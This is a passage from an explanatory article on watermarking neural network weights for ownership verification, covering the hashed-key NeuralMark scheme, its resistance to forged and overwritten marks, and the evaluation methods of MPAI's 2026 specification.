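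NeuralMark applies this idea to a message that the owner trains into the network. The owner hashes a random key to get a 256-bit message, which also determines the weights that will carry it. The owner repeats the message along the list of weights, keeps the weights that line up with a 1, and does the same to those that remain, for four rounds by default. With a message of 1010 and 16 weights, eight are left after one round and four after two. The owner then averages the remaining weights in groups and trains the message into the averages, much as Uchida and colleagues did.

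The verifier accepts a claim if the key hashes to the message and at least 88.29% of the bits, or 227 of the 256, read correctly. If the hash behaves like a random function, a forged key passes with probability below 2⁻¹²⁸. The forger can't pick a message and then fit a key to it, because any change to the key produces a different message and a different set of weights.

Yao and colleagues explain why the hash has to determine which weights are marked as well as the message. If the owner could choose the weights freely, a forger could take a trivial key, hash it to get a message, and pick a positive weight for every 1 and a negative weight for every 0. The message would match the key's hash and every bit would read correctly, even though nobody had marked the model.

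The secret choice of weights also made the mark harder to overwrite. When an attacker trained a second message into the same layer of ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.01, the detector still read 92% of NeuralMark's bits, compared with 62% for the scheme of Uchida and colleagues. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The largest language model in the experiments was GPT-2 Medium, which is small by current standards.

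Hashing doesn't stop a thief from training a genuine second mark into a stolen model. In all the overwriting tests, the thief's message was read back perfectly. Yao and colleagues answer that, of the two, only the real owner can produce a version of the model that carries just their own mark. This holds as long as the owner's mark survives. Their method also allows extra text, such as a name, to be hashed with the key. An owner could use this to give each customer a different message, although Yao and colleagues didn't test it.

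### What the MPAI specification covers

MPAI's 2026 specification does not address these questions. It mentions that watermarking systems may use cryptography against malicious users, but excludes cryptographic tools from its scope. It standardises how to describe and test tracing methods by their effect on the network's performance, their robustness and the computation they require. Version 1.0 evaluates three methods: one that writes values into secretly chosen weights, the trained mark of Uchida and colleagues, and a mark based on trigger images. The five networks it names all process images.

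Its results show no bit errors in the trained mark after added noise, ten more epochs of training, rounding weights to two bits, or removal of the smallest 90% of weights. But as in earlier experiments, the harshest settings also ruined the networks. Rounding to two bits raised the error of one classifier, VGG16, to more than eight times its original level.

In the specification for the method that writes values into chosen weights, a mark counts as found if the correlation is significant at the 5% level. An unmarked model would pass that test about one time in twenty, so an owner who checked 1,000 customers' keys would expect around 50 false matches. The lowest correlation in the robustness tables, 0.61 over 512 weights, corresponds to a z-score of about 14, so the mark would have passed a far stricter threshold in every one of those tests.
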